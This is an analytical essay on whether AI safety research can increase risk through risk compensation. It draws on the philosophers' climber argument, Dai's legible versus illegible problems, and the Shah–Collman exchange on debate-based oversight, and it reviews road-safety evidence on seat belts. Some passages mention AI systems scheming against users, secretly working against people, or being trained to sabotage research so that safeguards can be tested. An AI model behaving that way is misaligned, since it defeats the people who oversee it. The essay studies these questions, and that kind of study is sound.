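Whether a later disaster is worse depends on whether the damage has a limit. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher does not make the fall more harmful. The philosophers accept that if AI damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until AI reaches a level that might be fatal. If the maximum is human extinction, postponing it by ten years gives everyone ten more years. But the philosophers doubt that there is a maximum, because an AI might do something worse than kill everyone, such as torture people forever.

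### When failure is likely but not certain

If failure is certain, safety work can only postpone it. Without that certainty, safety work might also prevent it, and both effects matter.

Suppose AI development passes through three stages and then stops. A failure would kill 10,000 people at the first stage, 100,000 at the second and a million at the third. The chance of failure is the same at each stage, and safety work reduces it. The table shows the expected number of deaths under two assumptions about what happens after a failure.

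| Chance of failure at each stage | Chance of at least one failure | Expected deaths if the first failure ends development | Expected deaths if development continues after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 27,000 | 999,000 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 155,000 | 555,000 |
| 25% | 58% | 162,000 | 278,000 |
| 10% | 27% | 91,000 | 111,000 |
| 1% | 3% | 10,900 | 11,100 |

The climber argument works surprisingly well even when failure isn't certain, provided the first failure ends development. Cutting the chance of failure at each stage from 90 to 50 percent makes expected deaths almost six times as high, because AI is more likely to reach the later stages without a failure. The chance has to fall to about 2.5 percent before expected deaths drop below the original 27,000. But if development continues after a failure, every reduction saves lives. The numbers are invented, but they show that the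 argument depends less on whether failure is certain than on whether the first failure would end AI development.

The philosophers use the name "optimism" for the view that safety can improve faster than danger grows, which would take us to the bottom row. They give three reasons to doubt it:

- *Bottlenecking.* Safety measures rely on programmers, regulators, off switches and other things that sometimes fail, so there is a limit to how reliable they can be.
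- *The perfection barrier.* Near-perfect safety requires very fine control, while damage requires hardly any. Hitting a bullseye that covers 10 percent of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.
- *Equilibrium fluctuation.* An optimist might hope that more powerful AI will also help us make AI safe. But even if safety and danger grow at the same average rate, danger will sometimes get ahead. If Superman and Lex Luthor both keep getting stronger, one bad day for Superman is enough for a disaster, and the later it comes the worse it is.

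These are good reasons to expect that some risk will always remain, but whether failure is nearly certain depends on how the risk changes over time. A steady risk of 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of failure over a century and more than 99 percent over five centuries. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total chance of failure never exceeds 2 percent. The perfection barrier is an argument against such a rapid decline, but the dartboard is only an analogy, and we can't use it to work out how fast AI risk could fall.

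The philosophers are also less certain when they discuss people who think an AI Armageddon is inevitable. They say complete confidence would be unwise, because a superintelligent AI might ignore us as we mostly ignore ants. This weakens premise 2, since an AI that ignored us would be more powerful without being more dangerous. It doesn't contradict premise 1, because a failure that kills 10,000 people is much more plausible than Armageddon.

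The companion paper also does not claim certainty. Svarc (2025) objects in *Defending Alignment* that the companion paper fails to show that extremely powerful AI systems will engage in destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, only to give reasons to consider success less likely.

### Softening the fall

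You could put a net under the climber instead of giving her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues call this mitigation, and they don't object to ordinary cases of it. If an AI system is about to infect someone with a deadly virus, we should certainly develop an antiviral drug. But they doubt that mitigation could do much about a final catastrophe, because it relies on the same fallible people and devices as prevention, and because undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. Anyone can throw a stone into a pond, but cancelling the ripple would take extraordinary precision.

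They also argue that mitigation could do harm by changing when failures happen, even if it doesn't delay them on average. Suppose the damage from a failure grows with the square of the number of years before it happens. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average is still year 10, but the expected damage rises to 125 units.

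That calculation leaves out the purpose of mitigation, which is to reduce the damage when a failure happens. If the net also halves the damage in both cases, the expected total is 62.5 units. The philosophers recognise this when they imagine fixing handles to the rock face, which help the climber get higher but which she can also grab as she falls. They agree that this could be a great idea, because a fall from higher up might do less harm. Much AI safety work may be more like the handles than the chalk. For instance, a monitoring system might both prevent some failures and let operators shut down others early.

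### Scalpels, aircraft and door locks

The philosophers deny that their argument counts against safety measures in general. They say it doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, using checklists in aircraft maintenance, locking your front door or labelling medicines in hospitals. Sterilising instruments doesn't obviously enable them to become more dangerous over time, and locking your door doesn't lead to more powerful burglaries. So premises 2 and 3, they say, don't easily generalise.

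This seems right for labels on medicines and mostly right for door locks, but it is less convincing for surgery. Operations have become more ambitious, partly because surgeons learned to control infection, though scalpels haven't become more dangerous. Sterilising instruments has saved a great many patients, but if we looked only at how drastic an operation was when a patient first died of infection, we might absurdly conclude that sterilisation does harm.

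Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that aircraft are an even harder case, because maintenance checklists may have contributed to the development of larger aircraft, which have deadlier crashes. They answer that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the harm of an occasional crash, and that their argument would have more force if we were moving toward vehicles that carried millions of people at once.

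But checklists don't need this defence. Suppose that without them there would be ten crashes a decade, each killing 100 people, and with them there are two, each killing 300 because the aircraft are larger. The next crash is likely to be three times as deadly, but deaths per decade fall from 1,000 to 600. The checklists therefore save lives even if air travel has no other benefits. We have to count all the crashes, not just the first, because flying continues after a crash.

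The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Some holists defend AI safety work by saying that the benefits of advanced AI will outweigh even the risk of an existential catastrophe. The philosophers reject this as highly speculative, but they use the same kind of reasoning to exempt aircraft. They could reasonably reply that we know the benefits of flying and that a crash can kill only a limited number of people, whereas the benefits of advanced AI are uncertain and the damage might be unlimited. But then the difference between checklists and AI safety work depends on an estimate of AI's overall value, and someone with a more hopeful estimate could exempt both.

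In another footnote, they leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety. They say that premises 2 and 3 initially seem not to apply, but that this changes if one accident can trigger others. Such chain reactions would make any nuclear accident worse, but wouldn't in themselves make a later accident worse than an earlier one. The number of weapons or reactors would also have to grow in the meantime. Nuclear arsenals did grow for decades during the Cold War, so a device that prevented accidental detonations also meant that any first accident would come when there were more weapons to set off. If the argument implies that engineers should have left those devices out, most people would take that as a refutation. By leaving the nuclear case open, the philosophers also leave open whether their argument proves too much.

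So their distinction holds where a safety measure leaves the activity mostly unchanged, but not in fields where safety lets people attempt bigger and more dangerous things. To treat AI differently from those fields, they would have to show that an early AI failure would stop development, or that a late one would be impossible to recover from. They list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support, and such a ban would try to stop development without waiting for a failure.

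### Problems that leaders can see

Dai's argument applies only to some safety work, and he doesn't assume that failure is certain. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, until such a problem appears to be solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well go ahead without a solution. He says legibility is a matter of degree.

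Dai's examples of problems that are highly legible to most AI companies include a model that expresses a desire to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. He gave no examples of illegible problems in the original post, because most readers would not understand them or would deny that they were real problems. He later published a list of problems that he had tried to make more legible. One candidate for an illegible problem, raised in the comments, is gradual disempowerment, in which most people lose power as AI spreads through society, even if the systems do what their developers intended.

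Dai argues that solving legible problems brings forward the release of very powerful AI, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Suppose a company will release a system as soon as it has solved all the problems its leaders can see, which will take six years. Another team is working on a hidden problem that will take eight years, so the company will release the system two years before that problem is solved. If extra researchers help to solve the visible problems in four years, the release will come four years before the hidden problem is solved.

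In this example, the extra research removes a real danger, and the leaders correctly notice that the danger has gone. The research doesn't give them false reassurance about the hidden problem, because they overlooked that problem from the beginning. But the danger it removed was their only reason to wait. The result resembles the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe, in which alignment work makes a system just safe enough for a company to deploy. In the valley, however, the company knows about the remaining danger and accepts it because other people would bear most of the harm.

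Dai says that work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative" expected value for reducing existential risk, so he isn't claiming that it always backfires. His argument assumes that leaders would wait for a solution to a problem they could see, which several commenters doubted. It also assumes that someone would use the extra time well. If nobody were working on the hidden problem, waiting another two years would only postpone the release of an equally dangerous system.

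### Why he exempts work on hidden problems

Work on a hidden problem doesn't bring the release forward, because leaders aren't waiting for a solution to it. If the extra researchers in the example solve the hidden problem in six years instead of eight, the company releases the system on the same date but without the danger. If they instead convince the leaders that the problem is real, the company waits eight years and releases it with both sets of problems solved. This is why Dai says that making a hidden problem highly visible is almost as good as solving it.

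He thinks making problems visible is even more important than trying to solve hidden ones directly. Researchers are unlikely to solve a problem while it remains obscure, and companies are unlikely to use a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

As Dai points out in the comments, this means the same research can go from helpful to harmful. Suppose that a team is working on a hidden problem when company leaders recognise it. If other problems are still hidden, solving it would now bring the release forward, so the team should consider moving on to one of those. By the same logic, if no hidden problems were left, there would be nothing wrong with solving the visible ones quickly.

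The two kinds of work may be hard to separate. One commenter said that trying to solve a partly visible problem is probably a good way to make it more visible. Another gave the example of research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. If researchers keep building defences that others then break, the failures may persuade policymakers to be more cautious.

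A stronger objection is that Dai's comparison assumes visible and hidden problems are equally easy to work on. A commenter pointed out that a problem often becomes visible because researchers can demonstrate it in a real system, which also makes it much easier to study. They argued that the best time for safety work is therefore probably just before AI becomes dangerously capable, when the important problems will be easiest to see. If safety research progresses several times faster then, waiting could be worth losing some time on problems that remain hidden.

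Another commenter thought that researchers might accept Dai's logic but disagree about which problems are hidden. Some safety researchers believe that company leaders still don't see many of the technical problems that Dai regards as visible. These researchers may also expect the problems to become obvious as AI improves, in which case it makes sense to have solutions ready. Dai is more worried about problems that leaders might never notice without help.

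### Christiano's defence of human feedback research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an obvious test for Dai's argument. As Sterri and Skjelbred note, it has arguably been crucial for making AI systems reliable enough to succeed commercially. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, has defended research on it. As Dai restates the defence, scalable alignment is a less visible problem than the behaviour of current models, but researchers may need to learn how to align current models first. Scalable alignment means methods that would keep working as AI becomes much more capable. So even if Dai's argument is correct, research on human feedback could be worthwhile because it builds the knowledge and skills to solve the less visible problem later.

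This defence succeeds only if the research speeds up the solution of the hidden problem by more than it speeds up the release. In the earlier example, extra work on visible problems brought the release forward by two years. If that work also teaches researchers enough to solve the hidden problem in five years instead of eight, the company will release the system one year before the problem is solved, compared with two years before without the extra work. If it saves only one year on the hidden problem, the gap will be three years, and the research will have done harm.

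Dai doubts that the link between the two problems is as strong as Christiano's defence requires, and he questions how promising current approaches to scalable alignment are. He also asks whether there are problems even less visible than scalable alignment that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Even if human feedback research sped up work on scalable alignment by three years, researchers might learn nothing about these other problems and would have two fewer years to solve them.

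## The objection that the reasoning would condemn safety work in every field

Dai and the philosophers each tried to limit their argument to certain kinds of safety work. In 2024 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that another critic's argument had no such limit. He wrote that it "Proves Too Much" because it implies that most safety work in most earlier fields did net harm.

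The critic was Joe Collman, and LessWrong collects his side of the discussion in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*. He and Shah were arguing about *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which Shah co-wrote. The paper tested debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers to a question and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that people could one day use debate to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judges in the experiments, who were also language models, were right more often after a debate than after hearing a single model defend a randomly assigned answer. They were also right more often than judges who answered alone when the debaters had read an article that the judge hadn't, but otherwise debate made little or no difference compared with answering alone.

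Collman asked why anyone expected this research to make the world safer. He thought that before it produced a method that worked, it would probably produce one that seemed to work and then failed catastrophically. Debate might remove some dangers, but people who trusted it would take risks they would otherwise have avoided. He added that this was a general consideration, not an argument against all safety work.

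Shah didn't see the difference. He understood Collman to be saying that some fatal flaws will always remain, so carrying on leads to doom, and researchers should therefore leave some flaws unsolved in the hope that the failures persuade people to stop. Shah pointed out that this argument works only if doom is certain. If doom is only possible, removing some of the ways it could happen makes it less likely. Risk compensation could still reverse the benefit, but he thought that was unlikely enough to need a separate argument.

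He then asked whether people in other safety fields had mostly ignored risk compensation and still reduced risk. He guessed that nobody had thought about it much before putting seat belts in cars, though he said he hadn't looked into it. Road safety researchers had been discussing the idea since the 1930s, but his point depends only on whether seat belts save lives. Collman agreed that safety work in other fields had usually succeeded.

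Shah's objection is right about the simple three-step argument, which would condemn seat belts. But Collman had claimed only that risk compensation should weigh heavily when researchers choose what to work on. A consideration can apply in every field without leading to the same conclusion in each. Shah accepted that risk compensation can make safety work harmful, but he thought the effect was too small to change which projects researchers should choose.

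### The safety work Collman supports

When Shah asked for examples of good alignment work, Collman named attempts to prove that an AI system meets an exact mathematical specification of safety, the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave so that they can study it. He expected the mathematical and theoretical work to uncover deep problems, and work on debate to find and fix shallower ones, leaving a system that looked safe but wasn't. He still worried that the experiments might lead researchers to fix the particular faults they found without addressing the underlying causes.

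Shah noticed that Collman seemed to value these projects mainly because they might show that nobody has a solution. He concluded that Collman opposed work that offers an actual method for building safe AI. Collman replied that the mathematical and theoretical work, like debate, involves finding problems and solving them where possible. But he expected the deeper problems to be too hard to solve in practice, so Shah's description was roughly right.

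Collman also said that debate might turn out better than the alternatives once researchers had thought carefully about risk compensation. But he doesn't exempt much safety work. In another discussion, he guessed that most technical safety work does harm in expectation, and he asked researchers to make a clearer case for their own.

### Why he thinks AI is different

If seat belts save lives but debate research leads to more deaths, something about AI must explain the difference. Collman began by limiting his claim to existential catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system. For moderate disasters caused by people misusing AI, he thought other fields were a reasonable guide and debate research would probably help. He was also worried about AI companies and governments, not careless users. In the seat belt comparison, the users correspond to drivers, and the companies and governments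 correspond to car designers and regulators, who might act differently once seat belts exist.

He then listed several differences:

- People can build AI without understanding it. In most fields, anyone who can build a machine has a good idea of how it might fail, and companies and governments have learned to rely on this.
- One failure could be final. In other fields, accidents usually give people a chance to correct both the design and their estimate of the danger.
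- The most worrying systems are very general, so they could fail in a great many ways, and it is hard to show that researchers have dealt with all the serious ones.
- These systems will have learned in training to search for ways of achieving things. Scientists may not fully understand a germ either, but a single germ isn't general and doesn't do much learning of this kind.
- A new generation of AI can often solve new kinds of problems, so experience with the previous generation is less useful than it is with cars.
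- Unexpected dangers can arise inside an AI system. With a car, the big surprises usually come from outside.

Because one failure could be final, Collman worries more about the most overconfident decision-maker than the average one. He said he would be much less worried about debate research if only people as cautious as Shah used it. He thinks humanity is lost anyway if the most reckless companies can do as they like, so he focuses on futures in which someone restrains them. In those futures, the danger comes from intelligent, well-informed people who trust a method slightly too much.

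Another researcher, Fabien Roger, doubted that debate would fail without warning. He thought it could probably handle AI systems that were slightly smarter than people and secretly working against them, at least on tasks where training had exposed the systems to good alternatives. He suggested testing this by training models to sabotage research in fields similar to alignment and checking whether the safeguards stopped them. If such tests are realistic enough, researchers can learn from failures without anyone being harmed.

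Shah himself replied that Collman had listed facts about AI without saying why they should lead to much risk compensation. A germ is also dangerous and poorly understood, but it doesn't follow that people respond to vaccines by taking enough extra risk to cancel the benefit. Collman answered that his argument rested almost entirely on the fact that perceived risk can fall much further than actual risk. Researchers fix the dangers they understand and miss others. They also overestimate some dangers, but this doesn't make up for the ones they miss, because being too careful around fire, for example, doesn't prevent drowning.

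For example, suppose a company's leaders know about dangers that add up to a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and dangers they have missed add another 20 percent. A new technique reduces the known dangers to 2 percent. The leaders think four-fifths of the risk is gone, but the total has dropped only about a quarter, from 30 to 22 percent. If their policy is to release any system whose risk they estimate at below 5 percent, they will now release this one.

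In percentage points, however, perceived and actual risk both fell by 8. The leaders judged the technique correctly and were wrong about the hidden dangers from the start, so this is really Dai's argument. Perceived risk falls by more than actual risk only if people believe the technique removed dangers that it left in place. Collman originally feared this, because he expected debate to appear to work when it didn't.

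Even then, whether the technique does net harm depends on how people act on their false confidence. If the leaders in the example were going to release the system anyway, the technique would lower the risk from 30 to 22 percent however wrong they were about it. A commenter on Trammell's essay *notes on risk compensation* suggested that a project has a negative effect if the perceived reduction in risk is far larger than the actual one and nobody corrects the mistake, but that would not be true in this case. Collman's list gives good reasons to expect mistakes about AI risk, but much less information about how strongly companies would react to them.

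### When a weak measure displaces a strong one

Shah said that some of Collman's worries weren't about risk compensation. Collman had suggested, for instance, that society might overhaul how it manages risk to account for machines that their own builders don't understand. If work on debate makes that overhaul less likely, the loss is an opportunity cost.

Collman rejected the distinction because he counts failing to push for stronger safety measures as a risky action. If governments will agree to international controls only while AI seems very dangerous, then a technique that makes AI seem less dangerous prevents those controls. As with a driver who speeds up, a drop in perceived risk leads to a more dangerous choice.

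The two ideas overlap. A legislature that drops a licensing law because AI now seems safe is responding to perceived risk, while one that drops it for lack of time is not. The distinction still matters for Shah's objection. Seat belts may have saved thousands of lives and still kept the public from getting a better measure, such as much lower speed limits. Records of road deaths can show that belts didn't backfire, but not what would have happened if belts had never existed and people had demanded something stronger. So the success of past safety work is good evidence against the claim that such work generally backfires, but much weaker evidence against a claim about opportunity cost.

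Shah separately answered that the value of holding out for a stronger measure depended on how much people would give up for safety, how much time was left and whether the measure was feasible. He was more optimistic than most of his colleagues about the first two but pessimistic about the third. He put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5 percent, and thought it should probably be below 1 percent. He also doubted that safety research did much to lower that chance. Even if all work on building safe AI stopped, he expected companies to push ahead about as fast as before.

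Collman said that Shah had left out how much safety each measure provides, which is where he thought they really differed. He also worried that if officials see the safety teams at several AI companies working on similar techniques, they will probably assume that experts consider those techniques good enough. The researchers may privately believe that the techniques are inadequate but that nothing stronger is politically possible. Collman thought they should say so clearly and loudly.

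### Where Shah and Collman ended up

Collman eventually wrote that without impressive international coordination, "we're screwed". Shah accepted that if this is true regardless of what technical work people do, much of that work, including his own on debate, looks harmful because it weakens the will to coordinate. If it isn't true, technical work can lower the risk even without coordination. Shah had suspected this from the beginning.

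The table uses invented numbers to show why this matters so much. It compares two people who disagree about how well technical work can make AI safe. Both think that an international agreement would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 10 percent, and that technical work would lower the chance of such an agreement from 5 to 2 percent, a larger drop than Shah would accept.

| | Risk with neither | Risk with technical work only | Overall risk if nobody does the technical work | Overall risk if people do it |
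|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 88% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Optimist | 20% | 15% | 19.5% | 14.9% |

The pessimist should oppose the technical work and the optimist should support it, even though they agree about its effect on politics. For the optimist, the work would be worth doing even if it made a political agreement impossible.

But even the pessimist loses only 0.4 percentage points, because an agreement was already so unlikely. If the pessimist put the chance of an agreement at 40 percent, and technical work cut it to 20, the overall risk would rise from 58 to about 72 percent. The argument therefore matters most to people who think both that technical work is nearly hopeless and that coordination is achievable. Collman said Shah's low estimate for a ban didn't seem foolish to him. He preferred to concentrate on futures where coordination succeeds, since he thought people's choices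 made little difference in the others. This is a sensible way to look for useful projects, but it leaves out most of the futures in which technical work might help a little.

Collman did not think doom was inevitable. He said that if he expected humanity to have 25 years to get things right, he would probably welcome most practical safety research, including debate. He gave about a 25 percent chance that there was a low-risk way to solve alignment with the help of AI assistants and without a huge slowdown, but less than a 10 percent chance that people would find and follow it. He was relying on a judgement about current methods and the time available, and someone could share that judgement without doubting seat belts. The comparison with other fields led Collman to say what was special about AI, but it couldn't show whether he was right.

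### Christiano on work that makes no difference

Someone once asked Paul Christiano to imagine that, in 100 years, his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the long-term future, and to explain why. He listed several possibilities, roughly from most to least plausible. The first was that he had crowded out people who would have done better alignment work. Lower on the list were that he had made irresponsible projects look respectable and that he had convinced people to worry less. The last was that alignment research had hastened the arrival of dangerous AI, either because developers needed it to build powerful systems at all or because it let them profit from such systems.

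Christiano took risk compensation seriously enough to include it but thought other explanations were likelier. He also thought the question put the emphasis in the wrong place, because once people are making a serious effort to do good, the possibility that their work doesn't matter is usually far more important than the possibility that it does harm. Changing the world greatly on purpose takes a lot of effort, and he doubted that people often do so by accident. He accepted that perhaps half of all well-meant actions make the world worse in the end, but only because any action has countless unpredictable effects. He made exceptions for people who seek political power or try to undermine others, and he could see why biosecurity researchers should be especially careful.

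The person he was talking to replied that AI itself began with people who wanted to do good by building machines that could perform useful tasks. If that project could be disastrous, others like it deserve suspicion. The person also said that safety researchers might speed up AI more than their small numbers suggest, if they understood something important that the rest of the field had missed.

Christiano's point makes a large backfire less likely, but he recognised an exception. He thought a project's predictable harms would rarely outweigh its benefits unless the project was predictably pointless. A worthless technique can still mislead people who believe in it, and making something *look* safe may take much less effort than making it safe. Collman thinks debate is close to worthless against the failures he fears most. He and Christiano could agree about how often useful work backfires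 and still disagree about debate, because they disagree about whether debate is useful.

### Karnofsky accepts that almost anything could do harm

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had recently joined the AI company Anthropic when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in July 2025. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says that almost anything people do about AI could have unintended bad effects. He includes research on detecting AI systems that scheme against their users, which might give people a false sense of security or attract them to one approach when another would have worked.

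The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that some projects were now about 60 percent likely to help and 40 percent likely to hurt, at least over the next few decades. Karnofsky thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49. He still considered AI safety a great cause to work in, but said he had to live with the possibility that his overall impact would be negative.

Shah treats it as absurd that an argument should cast doubt on safety work in every field. Karnofsky, however, is willing to extend his doubts to other fields. He says the odds that bed nets against malaria, one of the most popular charitable programmes, do good are also very close to even if you judge them by their effects on all future generations. He means that bed nets might turn out to do harm over billions of years. He doesn't deny that they save children from malaria, and he agrees that people can be more confident about smaller-scale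 effects. Someone can accept all of this and still agree with Shah that seat belts reduce road deaths.

Wiblin then asked whether doubling every kind of safety work at once could really be only 51 percent likely to help. Karnofsky thought it would be more likely, because the good and bad luck of different projects would tend to even out. If 1,000 equally important projects each have an independent 51 percent chance of helping, the chance that more than half of them help is about 73 percent. With 10,000 projects, that chance rises to about 98 percent.

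This reasoning works for accidents that affect one project at a time, such as a researcher annoying the wrong official, but risk compensation could affect many projects together. If companies respond to safety progress in general by releasing more dangerous systems, doubling the progress might double the response, and the errors would not even out. Karnofsky recognised that his reasoning relies on projects not all going wrong together, which a critic who believes in a large offset would dispute.

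Elias Schmied quotes Karnofsky at length in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026). A false sense of security is part of one of its eight entries, alongside risks such as political polarisation and making it easier for a few people to seize power. Schmied is about 60 percent confident that AI safety efforts have done more good than harm so far, but says he hasn't thought it through properly and could easily change his mind. Because the list includes other risks, showing that risk compensation is small would not show that safety work is beneficial.

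### Hirschman on perversity arguments

Since at least the French Revolution, critics have said that well-meant reforms backfire. The economist Albert Hirschman called this the perversity thesis in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), and distinguished it from the futility thesis, which says that a reform changes nothing important. Perversity means an offset above 1, and futility means an offset of about 1. He noted that the two theses are hard to defend together, so different critics usually argue for them.

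One of his examples is the English Poor Laws. Critics said that giving relief to the poor encouraged idleness and so created the poverty it was meant to cure. In 1834 Parliament largely restricted help to workhouses, which it made unpleasant enough to deter people from applying. The results were so harsh that the perversity argument lost credibility for decades. It came back in the United States, where Charles Murray claimed in 1984 that welfare programmes had produced more poor people. People who withhold a safety measure because they expect it to backfire can cause a great deal of suffering if they are wrong.

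Hirschman argued both that reactionaries appeal to perverse effects very often and that such effects are much rarer than they say. He suspected that the argument attracts critics partly because it lets them feel cleverer than the people who designed the reform. He had also seen it fail in his own study of a 1936 Colombian land reform. Most accounts said the law had hurt the tenants it was supposed to help, because landowners responded by evicting them, but he found that it had done a variety of useful things.

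He did not think perversity arguments were always wrong, or that only reactionaries used them. People out of power use them against whoever is in charge. We also can't judge whether an argument is true in a particular case by its popularity with people who dislike reform. An opponent of AI safety research accused of using old rhetoric can reasonably ask for a better answer.

Hirschman's better answer was that side effects usually cancel only part of a reform's benefit. He thought that compulsory seat belts might make some drivers less careful and cause some accidents, but were unlikely to increase the total number of fatal accidents. He attributed this to governments making policy repeatedly and in small steps, which gives them a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it. That reasoning applies to seat belts, welfare rules and any AI failure that people can survive and learn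 from, but not to the kind of failure Collman has in mind, which would leave nobody able to correct the policy.

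## How much of the gain from safety measures has been lost in other fields

Shah and Hirschman both supposed that seat belts save lives even if they make some drivers less careful. Researchers have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with data from public roads and racetracks. A famous study of American roads and a study of Formula One racing both found that drivers offset the whole safety gain by taking more risks. Most other studies found a partial offset or no clear change in behaviour.

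### Peltzman's finding and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required carmakers to fit seat belts for every occupant, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windscreens that are hard to penetrate, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 percent higher without these devices, assuming the devices did not change how people drove.

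Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. He called this the result he was most confident in, as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He found that fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, and there were more non-fatal accidents. His tentative explanation, according to Econlib, was that people drove more "intensely" once a crash was less likely to kill them.

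This is an offset of about 1, but risk compensation may not account for all of it. Peltzman also included the safety that motorists would have demanded without any rules. If every buyer had wanted the devices anyway, deaths would have stayed the same without anyone driving worse, which would be crowding out rather than risk compensation. The evidence for riskier driving is therefore the rise in accidents and pedestrian deaths, not the unchanged total number of deaths.

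If drivers always used up the whole gain, making cars more dangerous would cause no extra deaths. Readers commenting on Econlib recall the economist Gordon Tullock suggesting that the way to get people to drive really safely is to put a sharp spike in the middle of every steering wheel. With an offset of 1, the spike would not change the number of deaths, and with a higher offset it would save lives.

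Peltzman's critics disputed the rise in pedestrian deaths. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined death rates he should have kept separate. If more people take up motorcycling, for example, more people will die outside cars however carefully car drivers behave. Robertson adjusted the model to account for motorcycles and removed some variables that he thought distorted the results. The revised model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths, and he found no effect on pedestrians. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published with a reply, makes the more basic objection that Peltzman's equations for trends over time, whose predictions he partly relied on, were unstable.

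Robertson (1981), in *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States*, used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 to estimate that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Regulated vehicles also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. But better brakes protect pedestrians directly, so this doesn't prove that people were driving as carefully as before. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour*, did find some riskier behaviour, but they concluded that the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. These researchers disagree about whether drivers reacted, but they agree that any reaction cancelled much less than the full safety gain.

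### Seat belt laws

Seat belts are a cleaner test than the whole package of rules because a belt can't protect a pedestrian. If people drive less carefully when they wear one, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) looked for this in American data from 1983 to 1997, when nearly every state began to require belts.

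Earlier studies had mixed results. Cohen and Einav list one that found an increase in fatal accidents after a seat belt law, and others that found more deaths among people outside cars. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people have a fixed target level of risk and adjust their driving to meet it. If so, any safety device would have an offset of 1, meaning that changes in driving would cancel its entire benefit.

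Cohen and Einav found that when laws increased seat belt use, fewer car occupants died, and deaths outside cars did not change by a statistically significant amount. The number of accidents did not change significantly either in the 17 states for which they had suitable records. The laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points where police could fine people only after stopping them for another offence, and by about 22 points where they could stop people just for not wearing a belt. Cohen and Einav relied on these changes because a simple comparison of states, which seems to support these critics, can mislead. States with more belt use have more deaths, both inside and outside cars, but people are also more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous.

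Cohen and Einav (2003) estimated that raising national seat belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, so belts still reduced deaths overall. But the government expected the same increase to save 5,536. If careless driving explained the whole difference, the offset (the share of the expected gain that was lost) would be between about 0.46 and 0.73.

Another possible explanation is that cautious people are more likely to obey belt laws, as research cited by Cohen and Einav shows. These people presumably crash less often, so persuading them to wear belts would save fewer lives than the government assumed.

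We can't tell from deaths outside cars which explanation is right. For careless driving to explain the whole difference, crashes would have to become 7 to 12 percent more frequent. About 5,000 people outside cars die each year, so this would mean roughly 350 to 600 more such deaths. One of Cohen and Einav's two main estimates implies about 400 more, with a margin of error from 400 fewer to 1,200 more. The other implies about 60 fewer, with an upper limit of about 280 more. Neither estimate is statistically different from zero, and only the second is hard to reconcile with an offset of this size. Their study therefore doesn't find a substantial offset, but it doesn't rule one out either.

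In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. They found that laws letting police stop people for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. Weaker laws had smaller effects, which depended on the statistical method. In most of their estimates, deaths outside cars did not rise. But when they gave more weight to states with larger populations, three out of four estimates showed a rise in these deaths after states replaced a weak law with a strong one. They consider this consistent with risk compensation.

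### Motor racing

On ordinary roads, the weather, traffic and mix of drivers change while researchers study a safety measure. Conditions vary much less in races run by NASCAR, the main American stock car racing organisation. The economist Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal, in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), that he and a colleague could study the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather.

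Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that drivers took more risk as their cars became safer. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that a 10 percent improvement in safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving. If this means that injuries per crash fall by 10 percent and crashes rise by 2 percent, total injuries fall by 8.2 percent instead of 10, so 18 percent of the gain is lost.

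The word "backfires" in Insurance Journal's headline is misleading, because the extra accidents were not enough to increase injuries. The evidence that NASCAR drivers respond to safety measures is strong, but the response is fairly small. Trammell, however, mentioned NASCAR as a field where the evidence for a large compensation effect was apparently especially strong.

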